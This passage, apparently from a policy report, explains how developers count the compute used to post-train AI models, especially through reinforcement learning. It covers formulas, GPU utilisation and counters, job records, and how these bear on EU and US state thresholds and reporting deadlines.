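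The main weakness of counting everything is that a project has no clear boundary. If a year of research on RL methods feeds into four models, a developer could assign all of it to each model, a quarter to each or none to any. Casper and colleagues accept that such grey areas are inevitable and rely on the itemised reports to expose abuse. A total that includes failures is also a weaker indicator of capability, since ten failed runs raise the total without necessarily improving the model. Counting everything would also put many more models over existing thresholds, because developers use so much compute for research. The itemised report is the most useful part of the proposal, and a regulator could require one whatever operations it decides to count.

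Pistillo and Villalobos would add fine-tuning, including RL from human feedback, only when it exceeds 15% of the compute used for the original training, either in one run or across all runs combined. They proposed this for the October 2023 US executive order, which didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining passed off as fine-tuning. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, Meta's open model, and no regulator could track them all. For a model trained with about 10^26 operations, fine-tuning that reached the 15% threshold would cost about $15 million, so the rule would affect only large organisations.

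The 15% comes from *Chinchilla*, a 2022 study of how loss, or prediction error, falls as training compute rises. Loss in the study's data varied by about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos treated a fall of 2% as the smallest reliable improvement. With the exponent of 0.15 that they use for the scaling law, the compute needed is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original amount. That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

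The calculation is sound for more training of the same kind, but not for RL, which can add a lot of capability without lowering pre-training loss. If Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's o1 is right, the 15% rule would exclude all the added training that made it a reasoning model. Pistillo and Villalobos concede in a footnote that some methods improve performance drastically with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

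The rule also creates a sudden jump in the count. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and post-trains it with 1.3 × 10^25, which is 14.4% as much. The total is 1.03 × 10^26, but the rule would count only 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. A little more fine-tuning would make the whole 1.3 × 10^25 count too. Of the three proposals, this one is the most outdated, because post-training now does much more than it did in the models it was based on.

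### The rules side by side

In the table, "silent" means that the text neither names the item nor has a general rule that settles whether it counts. If the wording still suggests an answer, the table gives that likely answer after "silent".

| Part of the work | EU, narrow count | EU, cumulative count | California, New York, Illinois | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Pistillo and Villalobos (fine-tuning above 15% only) |
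|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept rollouts | Silent | Silent; likely yes | Silent; likely yes | Silent | Yes | Silent |
| Discarded rollouts | Silent; likely no | Silent; likely yes | Silent; likely yes | Silent | Yes | Silent |
| Reward-model scoring | Silent | Silent; likely yes | Silent; likely yes | Silent | Yes | Silent |
| Reward-model training | Silent; likely no | No | Silent | Silent | Yes | Silent |
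| Teacher outputs | Silent | Yes, unless public | Silent | Silent | Yes, unless free and open | Allow for a compute saving of up to tenfold |
| Failed runs | Silent; likely no | No, if only lessons remain | Silent | No | Yes | Silent |
| Merged weights | Silent | Yes | Silent | Yes, if trained further together | Yes, unless free and open | Silent |

These gaps can decide whether a law applies. In the invented example, the model stood at 9.25 × 10^25 FLOP before the contractor's RL run in September, which took another 9 × 10^24. Assume that everything before September counts, and that the September run breaks down like this:

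| Work in September | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Generating rollouts that the contractor kept | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Generating rollouts that it discarded | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Scoring rollouts | 0.8 × 10^24 |
| Training the reward model | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Parameter updates | 3.6 × 10^24 |

Counting all of it brings the model's total to 1.015 × 10^26 operations. Leaving out the reward model's training, as the EU would allow, gives 1.005 × 10^26, still above the states' threshold. Leaving out the discarded rollouts as well gives 9.81 × 10^25, which is below it. So whether this is a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois depends on whether the discarded rollouts count, and none of the three laws mentions them. The term "reinforcement learning" is probably broad enough to include them, and a developer this close to the threshold would be wise to count them.

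## How does a developer calculate the compute of a post-training run?

Once a developer has decided which operations count, it can estimate their total by multiplying the operations needed for each token by the number of tokens, or by multiplying the speed of its chips by the time they ran. Annex A.2 of the European Commission's guidelines describes both methods, and providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. The token-based method works well for post-training if the developer has good token counts. The chip-based method can easily be wrong by a factor of three for reinforcement learning (RL), because chips do much less arithmetic per hour when a model generates rollouts than when it learns from them.

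### Counting from the model

When a language model reads or writes a token, the chip multiplies almost every parameter by one number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, so a forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for that token.

A parameter update also needs a backward pass, which involves two calculations of the same size. One finds how the error depends on each layer's inputs, so that the correction can pass back to earlier layers. The other finds how the error depends on each parameter, which determines how the software changes it. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N FLOP per token, and the whole update about 6N. For D tokens:

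Forward pass only: C ≈ 2 × N × D

Parameter update: C ≈ 6 × N × D

The formulas leave out small operations such as normalisation, which Erben and colleagues consider insignificant.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the second formula unchanged. If a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on a million examples of 2,000 tokens each and goes through them twice, D is 4 × 10^9 and the run takes about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP. D includes the user's requests, even though the developer trains the model only to reproduce the answers, because the forward and backward passes still process those tokens. D can also include padding. Shen and colleagues padded or cut every fine-tuning example to one fixed length and counted that length. This count is correct if the chips process the padding, but many training systems pack short examples together to avoid it, and then only the real tokens count.

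### Reinforcement learning

An RL run has up to three main stages. The model generates rollouts, which takes only forward passes. In many set-ups, a reference model then scores them. This is usually a frozen copy of the model from before RL, and its score measures how likely it would have been to write the same text. Training penalises the model for moving too far from the reference. Scoring takes another forward pass over each rollout. Finally, the developer uses some or all of the rollouts for parameter updates. The total is

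C ≈ 2 × N × D_gen + 2 × N × D_ref + 6 × N × D_upd

where the three D terms are the tokens that go through generation, reference scoring and updates.

Shen and colleagues assumed that every token goes through all three stages once, which simplifies the formula to 10ND, or 8ND without a reference model. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts sampling and updates separately. This is safer because developers often discard rollouts, which lowers D_upd, or train on the same rollouts several times, which raises it. Before RL began, Setlur and colleagues had the model attempt each hard problem until it got one answer right, and they also counted the forward passes for all the failed attempts.

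The figure of 2N for each generated token assumes that the software stores its intermediate results for the earlier tokens. Otherwise the model would have to reprocess the whole rollout for every new token. The prompt needs its own forward pass, and so does any text a tool returns during the rollout, such as a web page. If sixteen rollouts share a prompt, the software may process it once and reuse the result, in which case counting it sixteen times would overstate the compute. The overcount is small for a short mathematics problem but can be large when the prompt contains a long computer program.

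Other models add their own terms. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives separate formulas for prompt processing, generation, and the reward and value models. The extra output layer that turns a language model into a reward model adds almost no compute, so a reward model takes about two operations per token for each of its own parameters. If it generates reasoning before giving a score, the developer must count its output tokens as well as its input tokens. Because each term is separate, the developer can easily leave out any that the law excludes.

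### A 70-billion-parameter example

Suppose a developer runs RL on a dense model with 70 billion parameters, which uses every parameter to process each token. The model generates 10^12 tokens of rollouts, a reference model of the same size scores them all, and the developer uses half of them for updates.

| Stage | Tokens | FLOP per token | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 10^12 | 2 × 70 billion | 1.4 × 10^23 |
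| Reference scoring | 10^12 | 2 × 70 billion | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Updates | 5 × 10^11 | 6 × 70 billion | 2.1 × 10^23 |
| Total | | | 4.9 × 10^23 |

Counting only the updates gives 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the total. The compute figures in *Planner-R1* (2025), a study of RL for planning tasks, also leave out generation and reference scoring, because verl, the open-source RL software used in the study, did not report utilisation or FLOP for either. The 10ND shortcut overcounts, giving 7 × 10^23 FLOP, because it treats the discarded half as if the model had learned from it.

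If the developer had pre-trained this model on 15 trillion tokens, pre-training would have taken 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The RL run would add about 8%, bringing the total to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's 10^25 threshold.

### Mixture-of-experts models, long contexts and adapters

For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. Such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them per token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so using the full number would make the estimate 18 times too high. The Commission's version of the formula, 6 × P × D, defines P as the total number of parameters, but Annex A.2.2 gives this formula only for "some dense" models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses active parameters and leaves out the input embedding, a lookup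 table for tokens that needs almost no arithmetic.

Long contexts add work that the simple formula omits. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, takes more operations as the text gets longer. In a standard dense model, the extra work as a share of the simple estimate is roughly

sequence length ÷ (12 × width)

where width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. A 70-billion-parameter model might have a width of 8,192. At that width, attention adds about 8% for sequences of 8,192 tokens, a third for 32,768 and 133% for 131,072.

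The correction is usually small in pre-training. Attention made up about 2% of the arithmetic in Beam's pre-training, where the model attended only to tokens in the same document. Erben and colleagues found a difference of about 6% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens. They recommended a more detailed formula if training moved mainly to sequences above 100,000 tokens. That threshold is too high for RL, because at a model width of 8,192 the simple formula already misses 30% at about 29,500 tokens, and reasoning models and agents can produce longer rollouts. Some newer models use forms of attention that take less compute and need their own formula.

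Footnote 13 of the guidelines almost certainly contains a mistake, which would let developers ignore attention in almost every case. It treats the compute that attention adds as negligible when the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. By that test, the developer of a model with 70 billion parameters could ignore attention for contexts of many billions of tokens. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites compares the context length with the model's width instead, and developers should do the same.

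Adapters reduce the cost of updates, but by less than their size suggests. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. For a weight matrix of 8,192 by 8,192, a typical adapter might have 0.4% as many parameters. The frozen weights still take part in the forward pass, and the correction still has to pass back through them to reach the adapters in earlier layers. Only the third calculation, which finds how to change each parameter, is unnecessary for them. Erben and colleagues therefore count four operations for a frozen parameter and six for a trained one:

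C ≈ (4 × all parameters + 2 × trained parameters) × D

With LoRA, the updates in the example would take about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 2.1 × 10^23. Generation and scoring would stay the same, so the whole run would take only 14% less. Setlur and colleagues define N as the number of trained parameters, which causes no error when training changes all the weights. With LoRA, a developer who used that definition would leave out more than 99% of the compute.

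Speculative decoding, a way of generating text faster, can make the formula underestimate compute. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one forward pass and keeps those it accepts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version that proposes five tokens at a time. If the main model keeps half of the proposals on average, it processes two tokens for every one in the finished rollout. Generation then takes about 4N FLOP per finished token, plus the draft model's compute. A developer that counts only finished tokens will undercount, and neither the EU nor the states have said whether rejected proposals count.

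### Counting from chip time

The hardware-based method uses the formula

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, not parameters. L is how long they ran, in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s. U is the average utilisation, the share of that peak speed the job achieved. A developer that knows its GPU-hours can multiply them by 3,600 to get N × L. If the number of chips changes during a run, Annex A.2.1 lets the developer calculate each period separately and add the results.

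H depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each value. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in 8-bit. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. Erben and colleagues recommended the same rule because precision makes only a marginal difference to capability for a given number of FLOP. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic may shorten a run, but it doesn't reduce the developer's total.

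Developers often use lower precision for generation than for updates, so each stage may need its own H. If the developer can't separate the stages, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak for the lowest precision, which may overstate the total. Manufacturers also advertise higher peaks for sparse models, in which a fixed share of the weights are zero, but those figures are wrong for ordinary training. If the chips generate rollouts in integer arithmetic, the total may be higher under the state laws than under EU law.

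Utilisation is the hardest term to get right. Suppose the chips in the example are H100s that achieve 40% of peak for scoring and updates but only 5% for generation. Scoring and updates together take 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 246,000 GPU-hours, while generation takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 786,000 GPU-hours. Generation therefore accounts for 76% of the run's total of about 1.03 million GPU-hours but only 29% of its FLOP.

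Now suppose the developer has only the total GPU-hours and applies 40% to all of them:

1.03 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is three times too high because it counts the generation work eight times. The correct average, weighted by time, is about 13%. A simple average of 40% and 5% is 22.5%, which would still overstate the total by about 70%. Applying the update figure to the whole run is an easy mistake with software such as verl, because in *Planner-R1* it reported utilisation only for updates.

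### Testing the utilisation figures

For ordinary training, 40% is in the middle of the usual range of 20% to 60% that Erben and colleagues give. On newer Nvidia B300 chips, Beam's developers reached only 21% in steady pre-training, or 18% including slow periods after restarts, and 13.7% in a later stage with contexts of 32,000 tokens. Part of the drop to 13.7% may come from the method, since Beam's figure leaves out attention, which takes more of the chips' time in long contexts. Scoring resembles processing a long prompt, because the reference model can process the whole rollout at once. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) assumes 45% for prompt processing on an H100.

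The size of the error in the example depends mainly on how much utilization differs between the stages. If scoring and updates ran at 20% utilization and the developer applied 20% to everything, the estimate would be 1.9 times too high instead of three times.

Generation is slow because a chip must read the model's weights from memory for each step, which takes longer than the arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* works this out for a 70-billion-parameter model on Nvidia A100 chips. Writing one token means reading 140 gigabytes of weights and doing about 140 billion operations, or about one operation per byte. The chip could do 156 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so it reaches only 0.6% of its peak speed. Generating 64 rollouts together lets the chip use each weight 64 times per read, which raises the limit to about 41%. Actual utilisation is lower, partly because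 the chip must also read the stored results for each rollout.

Uneven rollout lengths lower utilization further. *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes how a few long rollouts can keep a batch running after the others have finished, leaving much of the chips' capacity unused. In *History Rhymes* (2025), the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase.

Published figures for generation vary widely. *Simulate Before You Scale* has the highest, assuming fixed values of 30% for an H100 and 18% for an A100. These values are based on published benchmarks of general use, not measurements of RL. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports measurements from 3.3% to just under 10% on a single H100. These support the 5% assumption, but they come from small audio models outside RL.

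The most relevant evidence is an RL run on 32 chips described in *Trust the Critic More* (2026). GPU time rose by 27.4 GPU-hours for each additional 10^18 FLOP of generation, or about 10 trillion FLOP/s per chip. If the chips were H100s, that is 1% of their peak. The 27.4 GPU-hours also include grading, updates and saving the model, so utilisation during generation must have been higher. If generation took half the time, utilisation during it was about 2%.

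The share of time that RL runs spend on generation offers another check. *EfficientRollout* reports an average of nearly 70%, and *History Rhymes* reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model. If the rest of each run had matched the 70-billion-parameter example, those shares would imply utilisation during generation of about 7%, 3% and 1.6% respectively. These figures are rough because the real runs differed from the example in many ways, but they fall in the same range as the measurements.

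So 5% is a reasonable assumption, but the true figure for a particular run could easily be 2% or 10%. The table shows how much this difference matters in the example if the developer still applies 40% to the whole run.

| Utilisation during generation | GPU-hours for the run | Mistaken estimate, FLOP | Times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.2 million | 6.0 × 10^24 | 12 |
| 2% | 2.2 million | 3.2 × 10^24 | 6.4 |
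| 5% | 1.03 million | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 0.64 million | 9.1 × 10^23 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.38 million | 5.4 × 10^23 | 1.1 |

In the 1% case, adding the mistaken estimate to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training gives 1.2 × 10^25. The developer would conclude that its model had passed the EU's systemic-risk threshold, even though the true total was about a third below it.

The Commission's own examples may include an error of this kind in pre-training. Annex A.3 estimates the compute for an unnamed language model with a billion parameters at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. The architecture formula would give the same answer only if the developer had trained the model on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other language model in the annex. The real utilisation was probably well below 50%, or the chips were also doing other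 work.

### The 30% margin

Annex A.2 requires an estimate to be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, "within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP is saying that the true figure is probably between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25, and the upper end of that range is above the systemic-risk threshold. The margin doesn't move the threshold, so a cautious provider would look more closely at any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24. Providers must also document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty. The definitions in the three state laws give no margin.

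Because the margin is "overall", it applies to the model's total compute, so a threefold overestimate of post-training can fit within it if post-training is small. If the pre-training figure is exact, the total stays within the margin as long as actual post-training compute is below about 27% of pre-training compute, and most published shares are lower than that. The margin is also meant for uncertainty, so a provider that knows it has left out its rollouts can hardly call the result its best judgement, even if the total is within 30%.

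Erben and colleagues preferred the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. They cited a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates in which the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also recommended calculating both and reporting the harmonic mean, an average that stays closer to the lower figure. This is reasonable when the estimates are close. In the 70-billion-parameter example, though, the harmonic mean of 4.9 × 10^23 and 1.47 × 10^24 is 7.35 × 10^23. The true figure is 33% below that, just outside the Commission's margin, so the average would be unacceptable even though one of the estimates was correct. When the two methods disagree this much, the developer should look for the cause, starting with the utilisation during generation.

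Close agreement between the two estimates can also be misleading. Developers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by 6N and dividing by the chips' peak speed, as Beam's did. Putting that figure into the hardware formula gives 6ND again, with the same omissions. The hardware estimate is an independent check only if utilisation is measured another way, such as with the chips' own counters.

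## What do hardware and software logs record, and what do they leave out?

Counters built into a developer's chips can measure utilisation, but they don't record which model the chips were training. Other records help fill that gap. The cluster's scheduler lists the jobs, the training software counts the tokens, and saved copies of the model show which job followed which. A developer that keeps these records and can link them can reconstruct its total compute later. Linking them is the hard part, especially for reinforcement learning (RL).

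### What each record contains

A scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, assigns chips to jobs. A training framework, such as Megatron-LM, is the software that runs the training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights.

| Record | What it gives | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counters | How busy each part of a chip was, often second by second | The model, the purpose of the work and usually the number format |
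| Scheduler | Which job had which chips and for how long, and so the GPU-hours | How much arithmetic the chips did |
| Framework log | Steps, tokens per step and often an estimate of FLOP/s | Work outside the training program, such as generation on other machines |
| Profiler | A detailed count of operations over a few steps | The rest of the run |
| Experiment tracker | Each run's settings, code version, data and results | Runs that nobody registered |
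| Checkpoint | The weights at one moment, often with the step number | Work done after the last save |
| Bill | Chip-hours or tokens bought, and their price | Utilisation, and often the model that the work was for |

When a developer buys synthetic data or queries another company's model, the only record may be a bill. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer often can't know how much compute such queries used, and they would let it estimate the amount from context and the market price of compute.

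### Why "GPU utilisation" is usually the wrong number

The chip-time formula in Annex A.2.1 of the Commission's guidelines includes the "average percentage of GPU utilisation". Nvidia's monitoring tools report a different measure under almost the same name. It is the percentage of a short sample period, at most one second, during which at least one kernel was running. *Understanding NVIDIA GPU Performance* (2023) quotes this definition from NVML, Nvidia's basic monitoring library. A kernel is a single program on the chip, such as one matrix multiplication.

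A chip that runs one tiny kernel after another can therefore show 100% utilization while doing very little arithmetic, as the cloud company CoreWeave warns customers in *Measuring MFU and job performance*. In *GPU utilization*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user running deep-learning jobs saw the figure jump between about 0% and 100%, as expected from a yes-or-no test.

The mistake is worst for RL, because a chip generating rollouts registers as busy almost all the time but spends most of that time waiting for data from memory. The 70-billion-parameter example took 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP over 1.03 million GPU-hours. If the developer put a reading of 100% into the formula, it would get 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 7.5 times the actual figure.

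DCGM, Nvidia's monitoring software for data centres, has better counters. One of them, SM activity, covers the chip's main processing blocks, but Nvidia's *Profiling* explains that a block counts as active even while its work is waiting for memory, so this counter is also too high for generation. The most useful counter is tensor activity, the share of cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication units are working. CoreWeave treats it as an upper limit on the utilisation to use in the formula.

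Tensor activity still needs a correction for clock speed, because chips slow down to limit heat and power use. Nvidia engineers give the correction in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026):

utilisation ≈ tensor activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

In one test, an H100 doing continuous matrix multiplication ran at an average clock speed of 1,352 MHz, compared with a maximum of 1,830 MHz for its matrix units. A developer who used the maximum speed to calculate FLOP would overstate the total by about 35%.

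The corrected figure is usually still slightly high. Chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill incomplete blocks with zeros, so they do some arithmetic that the model doesn't need. Pedersen and colleagues found that this added 2–3% on average for large matrices with convenient dimensions and about 5% for other large matrices, but more than 50% for some small ones. The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, so the error is tolerable for most training. The error could be much larger for generation, where one dimension of the matrix depends on how many rollouts the chip generates at once.

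Developers also have to make sure the counters are running. According to Nvidia, the counters need administrator rights and can conflict with profilers. While a developer pauses the counters to use a profiler, they return blank values, which the developer should treat as missing data, not zeros.

### How number formats change the result

Tensor activity measures how long the matrix units were busy, regardless of the number format. At full clock speed, 30% activity on an H100 means about 297 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic but 593 trillion in 8-bit. To calculate compute, a developer therefore needs a record of the format as well as the activity.

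Pedersen and colleagues pre-trained a model on 6,144 Nvidia GB200 chips, normally using a mix of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. They sometimes switched to 16-bit alone to look for faults. The chips still did about as many FLOP per second, but measured utilisation rose because it is measured against the chips' peak speed, which is lower for 16-bit arithmetic.

For mixed formats, they calculate one effective peak speed:

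effective peak = total FLOP ÷ sum of (FLOP in each format ÷ peak speed in that format)

If an H100 does half its FLOP in 16-bit and half in 8-bit, the effective peak is 1,319 trillion FLOP/s. A simple average of the two peaks gives 1,484 trillion, which is 12.5% too high. The formula is also partly circular, because the developer has to know how the FLOP divide between formats and normally gets that from the training software whose count it is trying to check.

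DCGM's general tensor counter includes integer operations, which count under the three US states' laws but not under the EU's. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* lists separate counters for 16-bit floating-point and 8-bit integer operations on some newer chips.

### How far framework logs and counters disagree

Pedersen and colleagues compared the framework's log with the counters on 608 training jobs run by an internal research group on H100s in August and September 2025. Average utilisation was 25.1% in the log and 25.0% in the counters, but the averages were this close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For individual jobs, the two readings differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the typical reading. A developer calculating the total for one model can't rely on errors in other models' jobs to cancel the errors in that model's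 jobs.

The team investigated the largest differences and found mistakes in the framework's formulas. It found a third case in a separate run on GB200 chips.

| Model | Utilisation in framework log | Utilisation from counters | Problem with the log | Log after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 54.3% | 25.6% | The formula assumed that the experts processed 2,048 values per token, when the model had compressed them to 512 | 18.5% |
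| 8-billion-parameter hybrid model | 24.5% | 15.6% | The formula treated every layer as if it were the same standard type | About 18% in later, similar runs, against 18.5–18.7% from counters |
| 8-billion-parameter image and video model | 26% | 34% | The formula left out recomputed activations | 33% |

The mixture-of-experts log overstated the FLOP about threefold. A regulator would have no reason to suspect the error, since 54% utilization is high but possible for a well-run job.

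For the image and video model, the original log was closer than the counters to the total that EU law requires. Providers can leave out recomputed activations, which the counters include, so the counters would overstate the legal total by about 30%.

Pedersen and colleagues go too far in concluding that large differences consistently came from the framework's formulas and not from the counters. After the correction to the mixture-of-experts model, the counters were still 39% above the log. The paper doesn't explain this remaining gap, or why the two measures differed by an average of 12 points for the 48 jobs on 16 chips. The average difference was below 5 points for jobs on 768 chips or more, but post-training often uses fewer chips, and the paper gives no separate results for RL.

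Many jobs have no utilisation figure from the training software to use for comparison. When the Nvidia team reviewed its own clusters, only about 20% of workloads had one.

### From thousands of jobs to one model

The contractor's RL run in the invented example shows how the records fit together. Suppose that the model uses 400 billion parameters per token and that the framework's log shows parameter updates on 1.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The scheduler shows that the update jobs used 2.9 million H100-hours. According to the counters, tensor activity averaged 40% at 90% of maximum clock speed, so utilisation was 36%. All the arithmetic was 16-bit:

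2.9 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.36 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The two estimates differ by about 3%, which zero-filling could explain. If the settings in the experiment tracker showed that the software recomputed activations, the developer would expect a gap of up to a third. Checkpoints connect the work to the model on sale, because the first update job loaded the version that the developer released in June and the last job saved the September version.

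In practice, the records rarely share a label. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* lists the labels on its chip readings, which include the machine, the chip's number and "modelName", which is the model of chip, such as an A100, not the AI model. The developer has to match readings to jobs by machine and time, unless its tools do so automatically. DCGM can track chip use by Slurm job, according to the wiki page *NVIDIA DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager)*. *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter Metrics* describes a label for the Kubernetes pod, the unit of software to which the scheduler gave the chip, but neither the Slurm job nor the pod label identifies the AI model that resulted.

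One training run can also consist of many jobs. The GB200 run that Pedersen and colleagues followed for about 30 days of running time had at least 174. When a job fails, the next one starts from the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. GPU-hours include both attempts, and so does a simple sum of the tokens in every job's log. The step number in the final checkpoint includes each repeated step only once. The EU probably wants repeated steps counted once, because its general rule covers compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the lost attempts didn't contribute.

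The difference is usually small. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced utilisation by only about 1% when Meta trained Llama 3. But they expect a failure about every 30 minutes with 100,000 chips. A developer that saved a checkpoint every ten minutes would lose an average of five minutes of work per failure, or about a sixth of the arithmetic.

Abandoned branches are harder to identify, because nobody knows at the time which branch the developer will release. The practical solution is to record each checkpoint's parent, meaning the checkpoint it came from. After release, the developer can trace back from the final model and add up the compute used by each job along the way. A merged model has several parents, so the developer has to trace each of them.

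The tree also has to show how each model contributed, because the EU counts the training of a model that was merged into another but not the training of a teacher model. A record with only "derived from model A" isn't enough to determine which rule applies.

Synthetic data can belong to several trees. Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP to produce a private data set and trains three models on it. Annex A.1 has no rule for dividing the compute, and its wording suggests that each model's total should include all of it. The three totals would then add up to more than the developer actually used, which isn't a problem for a threshold that applies to each model separately. The developer should keep the compute figure with the data set, because the team that trains the third model may have no access to the job that produced it.

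### Why RL is harder to log

Pre-training usually runs as one program, whose log covers nearly all the tokens. In RL, one group of machines may generate rollouts while another updates the weights, each with its own software and scheduler jobs. The training log then records only the tokens that reached the update stage. In the contractor's run, which discarded two-thirds of the 4.5 trillion tokens the model generated, that log would record only the remaining 1.5 trillion.

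The missing tokens may be in the logs of the generation servers, but those logs look like records of ordinary use. A server receives a prompt and returns an answer, whether the request comes from a training run, an evaluation, a data-generation project or a paying customer. Only some of these requests count towards the total, and they can be reliably separated from the rest only if each request is labelled. If the developer later trains on answers from an evaluation, it will have to change the labels on those requests.

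Developers often share generation servers between projects to keep the chips busy. Erben and colleagues warn that chip utilisation can't be measured separately for several processes on one GPU. They suggest using separate hardware for the work being counted, although this may slow communication between the chips. If a developer has divided a chip into fixed partitions, Nvidia's DCGM can report readings for each one. When one copy of the model answers requests from several projects in the same batch, the developer can separate the projects by counting tokens for each request, but not by either of these methods.

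Software logs can easily miss two kinds of token. If a system cancels a long rollout before it finishes, a log that records only completed answers will omit the tokens already generated. A log of generated text also leaves out the input that the server processes, such as prompts and web pages returned by tools. For an agent that reads long documents and writes short commands, processing that input could account for most of the compute.

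### A minimum record

A developer could reconstruct its total from one entry per job, as long as it writes a separate entry for each stage of RL. Each entry needs:

- the job's number and dates, who ran it, and the type and number of chips;
- its purpose, such as pre-training, generation, scoring, parameter updates or evaluation;
- the checkpoint it started from and any checkpoint it saved;
- the tokens it read, generated and trained on, including discarded and unfinished rollouts;
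- the active and trained parameters, typical sequence lengths and number format;
- GPU-hours and average utilisation, with the name of the counter;
- the FLOP estimate, the formula and the likely error.

Two shorter lists complete the record. One gives each checkpoint's parents and how the developer used them. The other gives each synthetic data set's source model, its token count before filtering, whether the data are public, and which models were trained on them.

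This would be a small amount of data, a few hundred entries for the GB200 run. One reading every 30 seconds from each of its 6,144 chips would produce more than 500 million readings per counter over the 711 hours. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators accept averages instead of logs for every chip. For RL, that works only if the developer averages each stage separately, because one average for the whole run hides the difference between generation and updates.

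The developer should write each entry when the job ends, while someone still remembers what it was for. It should also keep the entries for as long as it might train the model further, since an update two years after release could push the total over a threshold.

### What published guidance asks for

The EU asks providers for their total training compute and an explanation of it. Annex XI of the AI Act, which Erben and colleagues quote, requires technical documentation to include the computational resources used for training, such as the number of FLOP, and the training time. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) gives signatories a *Model Documentation Form* for this information. Signatories must submit the parts intended for the AI Office only when the office requests them. According to Mätzler, the office expected providers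 to have drafted their documentation by the time it sent its first requests in August 2026.

Erben and colleagues come closest to asking for the underlying records. Their list covers the chips allocated to each training phase, measured utilisation, the estimation method and its assumptions, the training time and the model's architecture. They would also like developers to provide a formula for each phase and a diagram of how data moves between phases. They don't ask for a history of checkpoints or a count of discarded rollouts.

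Casper and colleagues leave the detailed format of their itemised report to future standards. The Frontier Model Forum explains what to count but not which records to keep. The definitions in the three state laws don't mention records either, so a developer subject to those laws has to decide what evidence it would need to defend its figure.

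## When does a developer know its total, and when must it report it?

A developer with good records can work out its total after training, but EU law can require it to report the total before training starts. At the planning stage, the developer has a forecast. During training it has a running total, which may cross a threshold on a particular day. Later, once its staff have matched the job records and found the missing rollouts, it has a reconciled figure, which may change the date it crossed the threshold. The EU's deadline can run from the forecast or from the crossing. California, New York and Illinois set no deadline for reporting the total, but a developer's plans can affect when their laws begin to apply to it.

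### The EU's two-week deadline

Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" if its model passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The two weeks begin when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever happens first. Recital 112 justifies the earlier start on the grounds that companies allocate compute before they train.

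The European Commission turns this into a procedure in Section 2.3.2 of its guidelines. Before starting the large pre-training run, a provider should estimate the cumulative total, including the post-training it expects to do. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If the estimate is below, the provider should closely monitor actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle, and notify the Commission if the forecast changes.

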